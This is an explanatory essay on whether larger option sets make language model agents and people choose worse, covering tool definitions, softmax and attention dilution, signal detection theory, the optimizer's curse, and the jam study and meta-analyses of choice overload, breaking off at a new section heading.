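# Do more options make language model agents choose worse, as is claimed of people?

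## What it means for more options to make a choice worse

Choice overload is the claim that enlarging a set of options makes people choose less often, feel less satisfied with what they pick, or pick worse. Psychologists have argued over it since 2000, when two of them compared a display of 6 jams with a display of 24 in a grocery store. The same concern now applies to language model agents.

A shopper wants one jar of jam from a shelf of 24 jams. Someone else has asked a language model agent why a website crashed overnight. Such an agent is a language model that does a job in several steps, by searching, sending messages and so on. This one has 58 tools, which are outside functions it can call, and perhaps two of them would help. The option set is everything a chooser may pick from at one decision, and N is its size, so N is 24 for the shopper and 58 for the agent. Does a larger N lead either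 of them to make a worse choice, and if it does so for both, is the cause the same?

### Four outcomes that all go by the name "worse"

The shopper might leave without choosing any jam, which is called deferral. Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd (2010), in *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?*, warn that deferral can have several causes, though it looks like the clearest sign of trouble. One person is procrastinating, another prefers what is already in the fridge, and a third has decided that comparing 24 labels takes more effort than a nicer breakfast is worth. A large selection can even be a sensible reason to wait, since it suggests that good jam will still be available next week.

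A shopper faced with more options may also buy a jar but like it less, or regret the ones left behind. Researchers usually measure this by asking people how satisfied they are with what they chose, but Scheibehenne and colleagues point out that participants may well rate how tiresome the choosing was, or the whole experience. A satisfaction rating also normally requires everybody to choose something, whereas a study of deferral has to let people leave without choosing, so one experiment seldom measures both properly.

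The hit rate is how often the chooser picks the best or correct option. It can be measured only if somebody knows which option that is, and with jam nobody does. In tests of language models, the designers write each question so that exactly one option counts as correct (many papers call it the "gold" option) and the rest are distractors.

Last comes the value of the choice, which is how good the chosen option is, whether or not it was the best one available. Value and hit rate can move in opposite directions. Suppose an agent is booking a flight and finds three, at $300, $400 and $500. It takes the cheapest four times in five and the $400 one otherwise, so it pays $320 on average. Now add seven more flights, including one at $200 and one at $210, and suppose it takes the $200 flight half the time and the $210 flight the other half. Its hit rate has dropped from 80% to 50%. Its average fare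 has dropped too, from $320 to $205. Anyone scoring hits would say the extra flights did harm, and anyone paying the fares would ask for more of them. (Had all seven new flights cost $900, the same slide in hit rate would have been expensive.)

Research on people has mostly measured deferral and satisfaction. Nearly all the experiments that Scheibehenne and colleagues pooled recorded one or the other, and a few recorded how much people ate or whether they would swap their choice later. *When Product Assortment Leads to Choice Overload* (Chernev, Bockenholt and Goodman, 2015) uses four measures: satisfaction or confidence, regret, deferral, and the likelihood of switching to something else. *On the advantages and disadvantages of choice* (Misuraca, Nixon and colleagues, 2024) lists much the same measures. None of them measures how good the choice was by an outside standard.

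*Physician Trainees' Decision Making and Information Processing* (Barnes, Hanoch and colleagues, 2013) is one exception. It had 70 medical students and junior doctors pick a drug plan under Medicare, the American public insurance scheme for older people, for an imaginary friend called Bill. Each trainee chose once from three plans and once from nine. The researchers recorded whether the trainee found the plan with the lowest yearly cost and, if not, how many dollars the mistake would cost Bill, which gives both a hit rate and a value. But treating the cheapest plan as the right answer is partly a stipulation, because Bill also said he wanted a company he could trust. A trainee who paid a little extra for that would be counted as wrong.

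Research on models has mostly measured the hit rate, which makes it hard to compare with research on people. If shoppers buy less from a big shelf and a model picks the wrong tool from a long list, neither finding confirms the other, because they concern different outcomes. Similarly, evidence that shoppers are content with their choices wouldn't show that an agent will message the right people.

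### How options reach an agent

Unlike the shopper, who sees the jars, a language model works from its context, which is all the text it is given at one time, counted in tokens (pieces of words). Every option therefore has to be turned into text first, and there are three common ways to do this.

The simplest way to give a model many options is a numbered list in the prompt. In *Overwhelmed by Choice*, Lin, Seth and colleagues (2026) give a model an instruction, a question and a list of N options, exactly one of which is correct. N ranges from 5 to 160 in their main tests. In the basic version, called single-pass selection, the model sees all the options in one prompt and gives one answer. This is easy to score, but it doesn't let the model defer the choice, because the instruction is to select one option.

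A model receives its tools differently, as text in its context. According to *Define tools*, a guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, the developer provides each tool's name, a description of what it does and a specification of its inputs. Anthropic's software then writes these into the system prompt, the instructions that come before the user's own words. OpenAI's models work the same way. According to OpenAI's *Function calling*, the definitions take up room in the context, and the developer pays for them as input.

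Tool definitions can take up a lot of room. The agent with 58 tools comes from Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform*, which adds up the size of the definitions for five ordinary workplace services. The last column below is simple division.

| Service | Tools | Tokens (approx.) | Tokens per tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub (code) | 35 | 26,000 | 740 |
| Slack (messages) | 11 | 21,000 | 1,900 |
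| Sentry (error reports) | 5 | 3,000 | 600 |
| Grafana (dashboards) | 5 | 3,000 | 600 |
| Splunk (logs) | 2 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| All five | 58 | 55,000 | 950 |

That is about 55,000 tokens before the agent reads any request. But the number of tools is a poor guide to how much text they take up. Slack's 11 tools take up nearly as much as GitHub's 35, and *Tool search*, another Anthropic guide, puts 50 tools at only 10,000 to 20,000 tokens, or 200 to 400 each.

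Deferral becomes possible again when a model chooses among tools. By default, OpenAI and Anthropic both let the model answer without calling any tool, and OpenAI notes that it may also call several at once. Developers can often override this default and force a call, but Anthropic's newest models, including Claude Fable 5.2, return an error to any request that tries to. A test that makes a model name one option therefore removes the chance to defer, which many working agents have.

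The third route is search. The agent writes a query, and a search step returns a shortlist of K of the N options. Anthropic's *Tool search tool* works this way, loading only the few definitions that match. The agent can now fail before it reads any option, because the correct one may not be on the shortlist. Coverage is how often the shortlist includes the correct option.

Search results can also arrive gradually. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market in which agents acting for customers look for, say, a Mexican restaurant with free parking. The customer's agent searches, messages the agents of the businesses it finds, receives proposals and pays for one. Its option set grows as it works, and it has to decide when to stop looking and choose. The researchers measure how well off the customer ends up, which is closer to the value of the choice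 than to a hit rate.

### How a model picks

However the options reach the model, it chooses one the same way it writes any text. It assigns a score to every token in its vocabulary based on the text so far, then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The program running the model selects a token, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

A worked case comes from Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *Answer, Assemble, Ace*. Their prompt states that corn is yellow, asks what color corn is, and offers A (yellow), B (grey), C (blue) and D (pink), ending at the point where the answer letter should come next. The researchers compare the probabilities of the four letters, and the letter with the highest probability is the model's pick. If s is a token's score, its probability is

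p(i) = exp(s(i)) / [exp(s(1)) + exp(s(2)) + … ]

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose the four letters scored 4, 2, 1 and 1 (invented numbers) and every other token scored so low that it can be ignored. Then A gets 81%, B 11%, and C and D 4% each.

Whoever runs the model chooses how to pick a token from those probabilities. They can draw one at random according to the probabilities, in which case this model would answer B about one time in nine, or they can always take the most probable token. *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness* (2024) always took the most probable token, then searched the reply for the first "A.", "B." or similar and counted that as the answer.

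To choose the right letter, the model has to work out that the answer is yellow and also connect yellow with A. The second skill is called symbol binding, and a model that fails at it can choose the wrong letter even after working out the right answer.

The options in a list of 160 are labeled with numbers, and a number may take more than one token to write. Lin and colleagues therefore score each option by adding the logarithms of the probabilities of the tokens in the answer that names it, which gives the logarithm of the probability of the whole answer. A tool's label is its name, which the model writes before the inputs. Anthropic gives the example of two tools called notification-send-user and notification-send-channel. Their names are identical until the last word, so the choice between them can depend on a single late token.

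The scores depend on the whole context, and the model doesn't have to rate each option separately on its merits. Adding an option can therefore change the scores of the options already there. Many agents write out their reasoning before they pick, and that reasoning becomes part of the context, but they still generate the pick token by token.

Several of the usual explanations for choice overload in people, such as fear of regret or reluctance to spend the effort, have no obvious counterpart in this procedure. If longer lists hurt models, the first thing to check is how the added text affects the scores.

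### What changes when an option is added

Adding a 59th tool gives the agent one more option that might outscore the correct tool, even if the new tool has nothing to do with the request.

Adding a service also makes the context longer, by about 950 tokens if it matches the average of the five above. A model might do worse with a longer context even if the extra text contained no options.

The new tool might also be a near-twin of the right one. Two options' confusability is how alike their descriptions are, and so how easily a model can mistake one for the other. Suppose each wrong tool independently has a 2% chance of being a near-twin of the correct one. The chance of at least one near-twin is 1 − 0.98⁴, or about 8%, in a set of 5 tools, and 1 − 0.98⁵⁷, or about 68%, in a set of 58. A model that handles long lists well and is fooled only by near-twins would therefore make more mistakes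 on longer lists, and length would appear to be the cause.

Studies of people have the same problem. Scheibehenne and colleagues complain that experimenters have often not controlled precisely how similar the options were or how much information came with them. Earlier research on information overload measured the load as the number of options times the number of attributes describing each one, so 24 jams with six attributes each would have a load of 144. Misuraca and colleagues group the number of attributes with how they are displayed, and treat the attractiveness of the options as a separate factor.

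With a model, an experimenter can fairly easily change one factor and hold the others fixed. Lin and colleagues lengthen the prompt without changing the list of options by repeating a 47-token passage of neutral filler, which adds up to 7,520 tokens. They also compare short distractors with the same number of wordy ones. At N = 160, the prompts are about 13,100 tokens long with short distractors and about 20,100 with wordy ones. Filler cannot separate the effect of the number of distractors from the effect of how easily they are confused with the correct option. That requires choosing distractors by similarity, for example by adding twenty unrelated tools in one condition and a single near-duplicate of the correct one in another.

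The new option may also be better than all the old ones, as the $200 flight was. This is the ordinary reason for wanting more options. A new tool, for example, can make a previously impossible job possible. The usual test of a model rules this out, because the correct option is present at every N and every added option is wrong. Such a test can show how much harm extra options do, but it can't show a benefit.

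Different kinds of evidence isolate different changes. Filler experiments vary only the text. Tests with growing lists add competing options and text together, and usually change how easily the options are confused, but they keep the best available option the same. Tests that load a real catalog of tools tend to change everything at once, much as connecting another service does for a working agent. In simulated markets and sales records, an added option can be the best one available, but it is harder to tell which change caused a different outcome. At the jam table, some of the 18 extra flavors may have been just what a particular shopper wanted, and the experimenters had no way of knowing which.

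## Theory: how any error-prone chooser fares as options are added

An extra option cannot hurt a chooser who knows what every option is worth and can compare them without effort. If the new option is better than the rest, the chooser takes it, and otherwise chooses as before. De Lara and Dean (2024) explain in *Rational Choice Overload* that this is the standard view in economics. Natan (2025) notes in *Choice Frictions in Large Assortments* that in most economic theories of product variety, consumers like a larger assortment at least as much as a smaller one.

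Shoppers and language models make mistakes, and a longer list offers more ways to make one. Suppose each option has a true quality, but the chooser sees only a score, which is that quality plus a random error called noise. The chooser picks the option with the highest score. The noise is the same size for 5 options as for 500, so adding options doesn't make the chooser judge each one less accurately. The baseline for judging claims of overload is how well this chooser does as the number of options, N, grows.

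### One correct option among equally bad ones

In the usual test of a language model, one option is correct and the others are all wrong. Let d′ ("d prime") be the correct option's average lead over a distractor, measured in standard deviations of the noise. If the correct option happens to score x, any one distractor scores lower with probability Φ(x), the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. All N − 1 distractors score lower with probability Φ(x)^(N−1). Averaging over the possible values of x gives the hit rate:

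hit rate = ∫ φ(x − d′) Φ(x)^(N−1) dx

where φ is the height of the bell curve. The formula belongs to signal detection theory, a standard tool in research on perception. Bradley and Massof (2019), in *Estimating measures of latent variables from m-alternative forced choice responses*, apply it to visually impaired people judging faces.

The middle columns below give the formula's values for two leads. The last column gives the correct option's probability under softmax, the rule that turns a language model's scores into probabilities, when that option scores 5 points above every distractor. This probability is e⁵ / (e⁵ + N − 1).

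| Options (N) | Hit rate, d′ = 2 | Hit rate, d′ = 3 | Softmax probability, lead of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 92% | 98% | 99% |
| 5 | 79% | 95% | 97% |
| 20 | 56% | 85% | 89% |
| 58 | 39% | 74% | 72% |
| 160 | 27% | 62% | 48% |

If d′ stays at 3, the hit rate drops from 95% with 5 options to 62% with 160, even though the chooser is just as good at telling right options from wrong ones. At 160 options, that hit rate is still about a hundred times what guessing would achieve. A drop from 95% to 27% would mean that d′ had fallen from 3 to 2, so the chooser had become worse at telling them apart. To show that long lists impair a chooser, researchers should therefore calculate d′ at each N and check whether it falls.

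The formula also assumes that every distractor is equally bad, which is seldom true of real lists. If one distractor is a near-twin of the correct option, trailing it by only 0.2 standard deviations, the hit rate is at most 56%, even with no other options. That one distractor lowers the hit rate more than 158 ordinary distractors do at d′ = 3.

The meaning of the softmax column depends on how the program picks from the probabilities. If it draws at random according to them, the model gives the correct answer 97% of the time at N = 5 and 48% of the time at N = 160. Drawing this way is equivalent to adding a random error from a particular distribution to each score and choosing the highest result, so this model is another error-prone chooser with constant noise.

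By contrast, a program that always takes the most probable answer still picks the correct option every time at N = 160. The correct option has 48% of the probability, and the 159 distractors share the other 52%, about 0.3% each. The correct option is still 148 times as probable as any one of them, as it was at N = 5. Spreading probability over more options therefore can't explain a falling hit rate in a model run this way. Some distractor must have become more probable than the correct option, either because it scored highly to begin with or because the longer prompt changed the scores. An experiment has to measure whether the correct option keeps its lead in a real model as the list grows.

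### Options that are all worth something

Shops and markets seldom offer one good option and 159 worthless ones. Suppose instead that every option's quality comes from the same bell curve, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that the noise also has a standard deviation of 1. The scores then have a standard deviation of √2. Half of their variance comes from quality and half from error, so an option's expected quality is half its score.

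Let m(N) be the average of the highest of N draws from a standard bell curve. The highest score averages √2 × m(N), and the quality of the pick averages half that, or m(N)/√2.

| Options (N) | Best quality available | Quality of the pick | Score of the pick | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 75% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.82 | 1.64 | 54% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.77 | 3.55 | 23% |

Going from 5 options to 100 makes the chooser less than half as likely to pick the best one, but more than doubles the value of its choice. Both changes are in the same direction as in the flights example.

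That gain disappears only if the chooser's judgment becomes much noisier as options are added. If the noise has a standard deviation of σ, the value of the choice is m(N)/√(1 + σ²). If σ is 1 with 5 options, it would have to rise to about 2.9 with 100 options to cancel the gain. If σ only doubled, the chooser would still do better with 100 options.

A falling hit rate therefore does not by itself show overload. Where options vary in quality, showing overload would require evidence that the value of the choice falls. That could happen if noise grows steeply with N, if the chooser stops looking too soon, or if comparing the options takes more effort than the better pick is worth.

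Going from 5 options to 100 raises the quality of the pick by 0.95, an average of 0.01 per added option. A chooser who has to read every option would be better off with 5 if the effort of reading each one outweighed that small gain. A model that receives the whole list in one prompt also has to read every option, but the developer pays for the reading.

### Why a better pick can disappoint

The pick's score in the table is always twice its actual quality. A chooser who takes scores at face value expects 3.55 from the best-looking of 100 options and gets 1.77. Smith and Winkler (2006) called this *The Optimizer's Curse*. They wrote about decision analysts who estimate the value of several projects and recommend the one with the highest estimate. Even if every estimate is unbiased, the highest one is too high on average, because an estimate is more likely to win when it errs upward.

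*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof. The option that looks best has an estimate at least as high as the truly best option's, and its true value is no higher. Its estimate minus its true value is therefore at least as large as the same difference for the truly best option. Since the truly best option's estimate is right on average, the estimate for the option that looks best is either too high on average or exactly right.

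When all the options are equally good, the expected disappointment is 0.85 standard deviations of the noise with 3 options, 1.16 with 5 and 1.54 with 10. It shrinks when the options differ clearly, though less than Smith and Winkler first reported. Their 2007 correction gives 0.54 rather than 0.22 for three options spaced one standard deviation apart. The disappointment also shrinks when the errors rise and fall together, as they would if one wrong assumption inflated every estimate.

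This might explain some of the dissatisfaction that psychologists find after people choose from large sets. A shopper choosing from 24 jams may take home a better jar than one choosing from 6 and still be more disappointed by it, but only if the shopper trusts first impressions completely. Smith and Winkler's remedy is to pull each estimate toward what one would have expected beforehand. In the example above, that means halving every score. The order of the options stays the same, so the chooser makes the same pick but no longer expects too much of it. If some estimates are noisier than others, the correction can also change the pick, because the noisier ones should be pulled further.

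### When looking costs something

More options don't necessarily make people give up sooner, even if examining each one takes a little time or effort. Suppose a shopper knows how good jams tend to be, and each jar takes the same effort to try. The best plan is to set a standard and buy the first jar that meets it, and the standard is the same for 6 jars as for 24. A shopper who follows this plan and starts looking will leave without jam only after trying every jar and finding none worth buying. That can't be more likely with 24 jars than with 6 if the 24 include the original 6.

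de Lara and Dean show that deferral can rise with N if any one of three assumptions changes. Each look may cost more than the last, for instance because the shopper is getting tired. The shopper may decide in advance how many jars to try, and stick to that number. Or the shopper may not know whether this is a good jam shop. In that case a few poor jars near the front suggest that the rest are poor too, and the sensible thing is to leave, even if there is excellent jam at the back.

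An experiment tested these ideas on 621 people, who chose among amounts of money written as sums with five additions or subtractions. One amount, the default, was visible. The others were hidden, and people uncovered them one at a time in a fixed order, stopping whenever they liked. People took the default more often when there were more options, mostly because more of them began searching and quit before finding anything better. They also took it more often when the values they had seen suggested that the set was poor, and when the first better option appeared late. Both learning and fatigue seem to have contributed. The advance-planning account explained the results less well, because the best value seen so far helped to predict when people stopped.

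*Rational Choice Overload* argues that these results count against the idea that people avoid large sets out of dread, since such people would never start searching. This argument seems fair when the options are sums of money. It is less clear for jam or pension plans, where people may not know what they want and can regret misjudging what they like as well as miscalculating.

Kuksov and Villas-Boas (2009), in *When More Alternatives Lead to Less Choice*, keep the cost per look constant and change the seller instead. Imagine tastes spread along a line from 0 to 1, with a firm placing its n products evenly along it. A shopper knows how many products there are but not which is which. Each look costs c, and a product at distance d from the shopper's ideal loses t × d in value. With one product, in the middle, nobody has to look at anything, and the average misfit costs t/4. With more products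 a closer match exists, but finding it takes longer. If every shopper keeps looking until they find the closest product, the best number is about

n = √(t/(2c) − 1)

which gives 3 products when a look costs a twentieth of t, and 7 when it costs a hundredth. With far more products than that, some shoppers work out that the search isn't worth starting.

The result depends on the even spacing. When there are few products, a shopper who rejects one learns a good deal about where the others must be. With many products, the shopper learns less. If the products are unrelated to one another, the best number of products is infinite. Kuksov and Villas-Boas therefore predict less overload when people believe that nobody arranged the options strategically. They also predict that people with mainstream tastes will prefer small sets and people with unusual tastes larger ones.

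These accounts matter mainly when an agent has to search, and have little bearing on single-pass selection. An agent that pays the first business that makes it an acceptable offer is stopping its search early, whatever its reasons.

### What the length of a list may reveal

In *Contextual Inference in Markets*, Emir Kamenica (2008) argues that choice overload can also arise among rational buyers, because they can infer something about the products from the size of a seller's range. A seller introduces the most popular varieties first, so each addition lowers the average popularity of the range. Suppose 40% of people like the most popular jam, 30% the next, then 20% and 10%. Someone who knows nothing about jam and picks at random has a 40% chance of liking the result if the shop sells one kind, 35% if it sells two and 25% if it sells four, so it is sensible for them to buy less readily from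 the larger range.

This account predicts overload among uninformed buyers who think the seller knows the market, and none among people who know their favorite flavor. De Lara and Dean's experiment doesn't count heavily against it, because they told people how the computer had drawn the values, so people had nothing to infer from the size of the set. The experiment did show that overload can occur without any such inference. The account gives even less reason to expect overload when an experimenter tests a model by adding distractors at random, although a model could in principle have picked up the habit of drawing such inferences from human writing.

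Hick's law, from the early 1950s, describes how the time needed to make a choice grows with the number of options. William Hick sat people in front of ten lamps, each paired with a key under a different finger, and timed how quickly they pressed the right key when a lamp lit up. For N equally likely signals, the time is roughly b × log₂(N + 1), where b is a constant fitted to the data. By this formula, choosing among 160 options would take less than three times as long as choosing among 5.

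Hick's law is often applied to menus and shelves, where it may not hold. Someone looking for a word in an unordered list has to read the entries one by one, so 32 times as many entries take about 32 times as long. The law also predicts how long a decision takes rather than how good it is, so it is relevant to overload only through the extra time that more options require, and the increase it predicts is mild.

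### Attention inside the model

Language models could have an additional problem, because they also use softmax internally, many times for each token they write. A model gathers information from its context through attention heads. Each head scores every token in the context for relevance, uses softmax to turn the scores into weights that add up to 1, and passes on the weighted average of what the tokens contain.

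Dilution is more serious in an attention head than in the final answer because the head averages over the options. Suppose, for simplicity, that each option is a single token and that a head scores the correct one 5 points above each of 159 others. The correct option gets 48% of the weight, and the rest of the output is a blend of the distractors. The later parts of the model work with that mixture, so the final scores may change and a different option may come out on top.

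Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, prove that if the gap between an attention head's highest and lowest scores never exceeds δ, then no token among n can have a weight above e^δ/n, which shrinks toward zero as n grows. They also show that the gap has such a limit in models of the usual design.

The larger the gap δ, the longer a list can grow before a head can no longer concentrate its attention on one item. On a code file of about 4,000 tokens, the researchers found an average gap of 5.69 in Gemma 2B, a small model from Google. A head with that gap could give a single token at most 7% of its weight. A head with the largest gap they found, 14.78, could give one token over 99%. The theorem therefore allows a model's sharpest heads to focus on one item in a very long list, even when its typical heads no longer can.

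The effect is easy to produce in a toy model. Veličković and colleagues trained a network with a single attention head to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. It was right 98.6% of the time with 16 items, 89.7% with 128, 53.8% with 1,024 and 12.4% with 16,384. Sharpening the attention weights on longer lists raised accuracy at 1,024 items only to 57.7%. Putting all the weight on the top-scoring item doesn't solve the problem either, because on long lists the head sometimes gives the top score to the wrong item.

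In *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) followed the process in a small language model trained on sets of 256 documents to name the one that answers a question. On one collection of web questions, it named the right document 95.8% of the time at about 45,000 tokens, and 0.2% of the time with 10,000 documents. In one layer, the right document's share of the attention output fell from 0.91 to 0.01 as the collection grew. Individual attention heads still ranked that document first more often than the model named it, so some of the information was present but lost before the model answered.

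Sharpening the scores as N grew and having some layers attend to fewer documents raised accuracy with 10,000 documents from 0.2% to 20.0%. This is good evidence that dilution had caused much of the collapse, but 20.0% is still far below 95.8%. A conventional search model scores each document separately and so can't suffer from this kind of dilution, yet its accuracy fell almost as far, from 95.5% to 20.2%. Most of the remaining loss probably comes from having thousands more documents to confuse with the right one, as the signal-detection formula predicts.

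The sharpening works by multiplying the scores by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the length. A logarithm is the natural choice because, in the softmax example, keeping the correct option at 97% when N goes from 5 to 160 requires its lead to grow from 5 to about 8.7, and each further doubling of N adds about 0.7 to the lead required. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers*, derive logarithmic scaling for a simplified model of attention and note that the Qwen models already use a version of it. If the scaling is too weak, all the tokens become nearly indistinguishable, and if it is too strong, each token attends only to itself.

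Hayase and Karakida (2026) prove in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention* that how much sharpening an attention head needs depends on how many tokens score close to the top one, not on context length alone. Ten tokens that score 1 point below the top token cut its weight to 21%, while a thousand that score 9 points below leave it with 89%.

The dilution account therefore has two versions that experiments can distinguish. If length alone dilutes attention, a few thousand tokens of neutral filler should worsen a model's choices about as much as distractors of the same length. If close competitors cause the problem, filler should do little harm, while a handful of very similar options should do a lot, even in a short prompt.

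## Experiments on people and the meta-analyses that pool them

The theories above allow for choice overload in people but don't require it, so only experiments can show whether it happens. Psychologists have run dozens, mostly with food and other small purchases, and their results conflict.

### The jam study and its companions

Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper began the modern argument with *When Choice Is Demotivating* (2000). They set up a tasting table at the entrance of an upscale grocery store, sometimes with 6 exotic jams and sometimes with 24. Everyone who came over got a coupon for a dollar off any jam of that brand, so the researchers could count who bought one. About 60% of passers-by stopped at the large display and 40% at the small one. But 30% of those who stopped at the small display bought a jar, compared with 3% at the large one. The experiment measured deferral, meaning whether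 people left without buying, and did not measure whether buyers liked the jam they chose.

About 12% of all the people who walked past the small display bought jam, compared with 2% of those who walked past the large one. The large display may have attracted more people who were merely curious, but that can't explain a gap among everyone who passed. A more serious problem is that there was only one table, so everyone in the store at a given time saw the same display. A rushed or crowded hour would have affected many shoppers at once, and the result therefore rests on less evidence than 249 independent tasters would provide.

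In a companion experiment, people chose one chocolate from either 6 or 30. Scheibehenne and colleagues recount that those who chose from 30 enjoyed choosing more but found it harder and more frustrating. They rated the chocolate they picked at 5.5 out of 7, against 6.3 for those who chose from 6. When offered a box of chocolates instead of money for taking part, 12% of those who had chosen from 30 accepted, compared with 48% of those who had chosen from 6. The rating measures satisfaction. The response to the box is closer to a measure of deferral, although it concerns a new choice.

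Iyengar and Lepper also found that students wrote worse essays when they had more topics to choose from. The grades reflect the writing as well as the topic, so we can't tell from them whether students chose worse topics or were less motivated.

Other researchers soon reported similar effects with pens, coffee and gift boxes. In the pen experiment, about 70% of people were willing to buy when they had 8 to 14 pens to choose from, and 33% when they had 16 to 20.

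### Attempts to repeat the results

In his dissertation, *The Effect of Having Too Much Choice* (2008), Benjamin Scheibehenne tried to repeat the large effects in three experiments with 850 people in total. He found no overload in any of them. The largest experiment repeated the jam study with 504 shoppers in an upscale German supermarket. The other two used red wine and jelly beans. Rainer Greifeneder repeated the chocolate experiment with 80 people and found no difference between the small and large sets.

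Chance is unlikely to explain why the two jam studies disagree. A gap of 30% against 3% is far too big to arise by chance among 249 independent shoppers, and the German study was large enough that it would probably have detected an effect a third as big. Something else must have differed between the two stores. The researchers suggested culture or small changes in procedure. That is plausible, but it would mean that the original effect is fragile.

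Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd (2009), in *What Moderates the Too-Much-Choice Effect?*, ran experiments with 598 participants in Germany and the United States to find out what makes the effect appear. In one, students in Berlin entered a lottery and said beforehand whether they would rather win €30 in cash or a €40 restaurant voucher. Some had 5 restaurants to choose from and others had 30. For the small set, the researchers chose restaurants that had proved popular in the large one, which should have made overload easier to find. Yet 35% took the voucher when there were 30 restaurants, and 30% when there were 5.

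They then gave people a euro or a dollar to keep or donate to a charity on a list. The decision was anonymous, and keeping the money counted as choosing nothing.

| Charities on the list | Donated, small list | Donated, larger lists |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, well known | 83% (2 charities) | 93% (30) |
| Germany, little known | 66% (5) | 68% (40) |
| United States | 81% (5) | 87% (40), 87% (79) |
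| Germany, little known, donors must explain their choice | 88% (5) | 72% (40), 74% (80) |

Only the last row shows overload. In that experiment, people who donated had to write down why they chose that charity over the others. Explanations averaged 74 characters for the short list and about 100 for the longer ones, so the task seems to have been harder with more charities to argue against. The evidence is thin, though, because the differences are statistically significant only in a one-sided test, which looks for overload and ignores the opposite effect. A two-sided test gives p-values of about 0.07 and 0.10, above the usual 0.05 threshold. The researchers also didn't randomly assign people to give reasons; the requirement applied to the whole experiment.

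In a final experiment, each person chose a classical recording once from 6 and once from 30. The researchers tested each person with both sets because most studies compare separate groups, which would show no overall difference if large sets made choosing worse for half of the people and better for the other half. They also measured how far people searched, how much they knew about classical music and how strongly they tended to insist on the best. None of these measures reliably distinguished people who were worse off with the larger set from those who weren't.

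### Pooling fifty experiments

A meta-analysis combines many experiments to estimate an effect more precisely than any one of them can. Some experimenters count jars sold and others collect ratings out of 7, so the results need a common scale. In their 2010 meta-analysis, Scheibehenne and colleagues used an effect size called Cohen's d, the difference between the averages of the small-set and large-set groups divided by the standard deviation within the groups. They made d positive when the larger set did worse and negative when it did better.

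The effect size (d) was 0.77 in the original jam study and 0.02 in the German repeat. If the studies had measured satisfaction, a d of 0.77 would mean that a random person from the small-set group was more satisfied than a random person from the large-set group about 71% of the time. With a d of 0.02, that would happen 51% of the time, which is close to chance.

The team gathered every randomized experiment it could find, published or not, in which people chose from sets of different sizes. There were 50 experiments with 5,036 participants. Some experiments had several conditions, which brought the number of comparisons to 63. The small sets had 7 options on average and the large ones 34, and the options ranged from jelly beans to mutual funds and dating partners. The model for pooling them was

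dᵢ = D + uᵢ + eᵢ

where dᵢ is the effect measured in comparison i, and D is the average effect. The term uᵢ is how far the true effect in that comparison departs from the average, perhaps because the products or instructions were different. The last term, eᵢ, is sampling error, which is considerable when a typical comparison involves 80 people.

D was 0.02, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.12, so any average effect of the number of options on these people was small. But the true effects varied widely between experiments, with a standard deviation of about 0.35. If they follow a bell curve, as the model assumes, about 30% of such experiments have a true overload effect of at least 0.2, which psychologists would call small but real. About 26% have an effect at least that large in the opposite direction.

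Much of this variation came from a few experiments with very large effects. When the team dropped the six highest and six lowest results, the average stayed at zero, so it doesn't depend on those extremes. The share of variation the team attributed to real differences fell from 68% to 22%. That fall isn't evidence that the dropped experiments were wrong, because removing the extremes makes any collection of results look more uniform.

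The team then looked for features of the experiments that went with larger or smaller effects. Where people had expertise or clear preferences before they chose, d was lower by 0.50, enough to turn mild overload into a clear benefit from more options. Kamenica's theory explains why such people would escape overload, but not why they would gain. They may gain because a longer list is more likely to include their favorite.

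Larger sets also looked better in experiments that measured how much people consumed. In these few experiments, people ate more jelly beans when there was more variety, though it is debatable whether eating more made them better off.

Effects were about the same for real and hypothetical choices, for satisfaction and deferral, and for experiments inside and outside the United States. The size of the large set also made no detectable difference. Some researchers expect extra options to help people up to a point and harm them beyond it, but a curve of that shape explained only 2% of the variation. This is a weak test because choosing among thirty pens is easier than choosing among thirty mutual funds, so each product could have its own turning point and the pooled data would still show no curve.

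### What might bring overload on

Chernev and colleagues focused their 2015 meta-analysis on the variation. They pooled 99 observations from 7,202 people and identified four moderators, conditions that make the effect stronger, weaker or reversed. Overload is more likely when the set of options is complex (for example, because no option is clearly the best), when the task is difficult, when people are unsure what they like, and when they want to spend as little effort as possible.

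Some experiments in the 2010 data deliberately varied conditions like these. The table gives the effect size for each half of six such experiments. Positive numbers mean overload.

| Options | Outcome | Condition expected to cause overload | d | Contrasting condition | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chocolates, 4 or 16 | Wanting to swap later | No ideal chocolate in mind | 0.72 | Ideal chocolate in mind | −0.36 |
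| Coffees, 5 or 50 | Satisfaction | Unfamiliar with coffee | 0.64 | Familiar with coffee | 0.09 |
| Chocolates, 6 or 30 | Satisfaction | Rushed | 1.21 | Not rushed | 0.08 |
| Pencils, 6 or 30 | Satisfaction | Six attributes each | 0.81 | One attribute each | −0.12 |
| MP3 players, 6 or 30 | Satisfaction | Nine attributes each | 0.54 | Four attributes each | −0.28 |
| Jelly beans, 10 or 50 | Buying | Pick one, then decide whether to buy | 0.22 | Decide whether to buy, then pick | −0.67 |

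The first condition produced more overload in every row, and the effect changed direction in four of the six. The comparison by number of attributes is especially useful because the number of options stayed the same. People had no trouble choosing among thirty pencils when they had one fact about each, but they did when they had six facts about each, 180 in total. This suggests that some choice overload comes from the amount of information.

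The experiments were small, though. The rushed condition had only 21 people in total, and its true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to more than 2. An experiment with vacation packages found no significant effect of set size, either in people with expertise or in people without it.

Scheibehenne and colleagues mention that large sets may also raise expectations that the chosen option then fails to meet, as the optimizer's curse would predict. People were less satisfied after choosing among 32 camcorders than among 8 (d = 0.32), and after choosing among 300 wallpapers than among 60 (d = 0.54).

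### What an average of zero can hide

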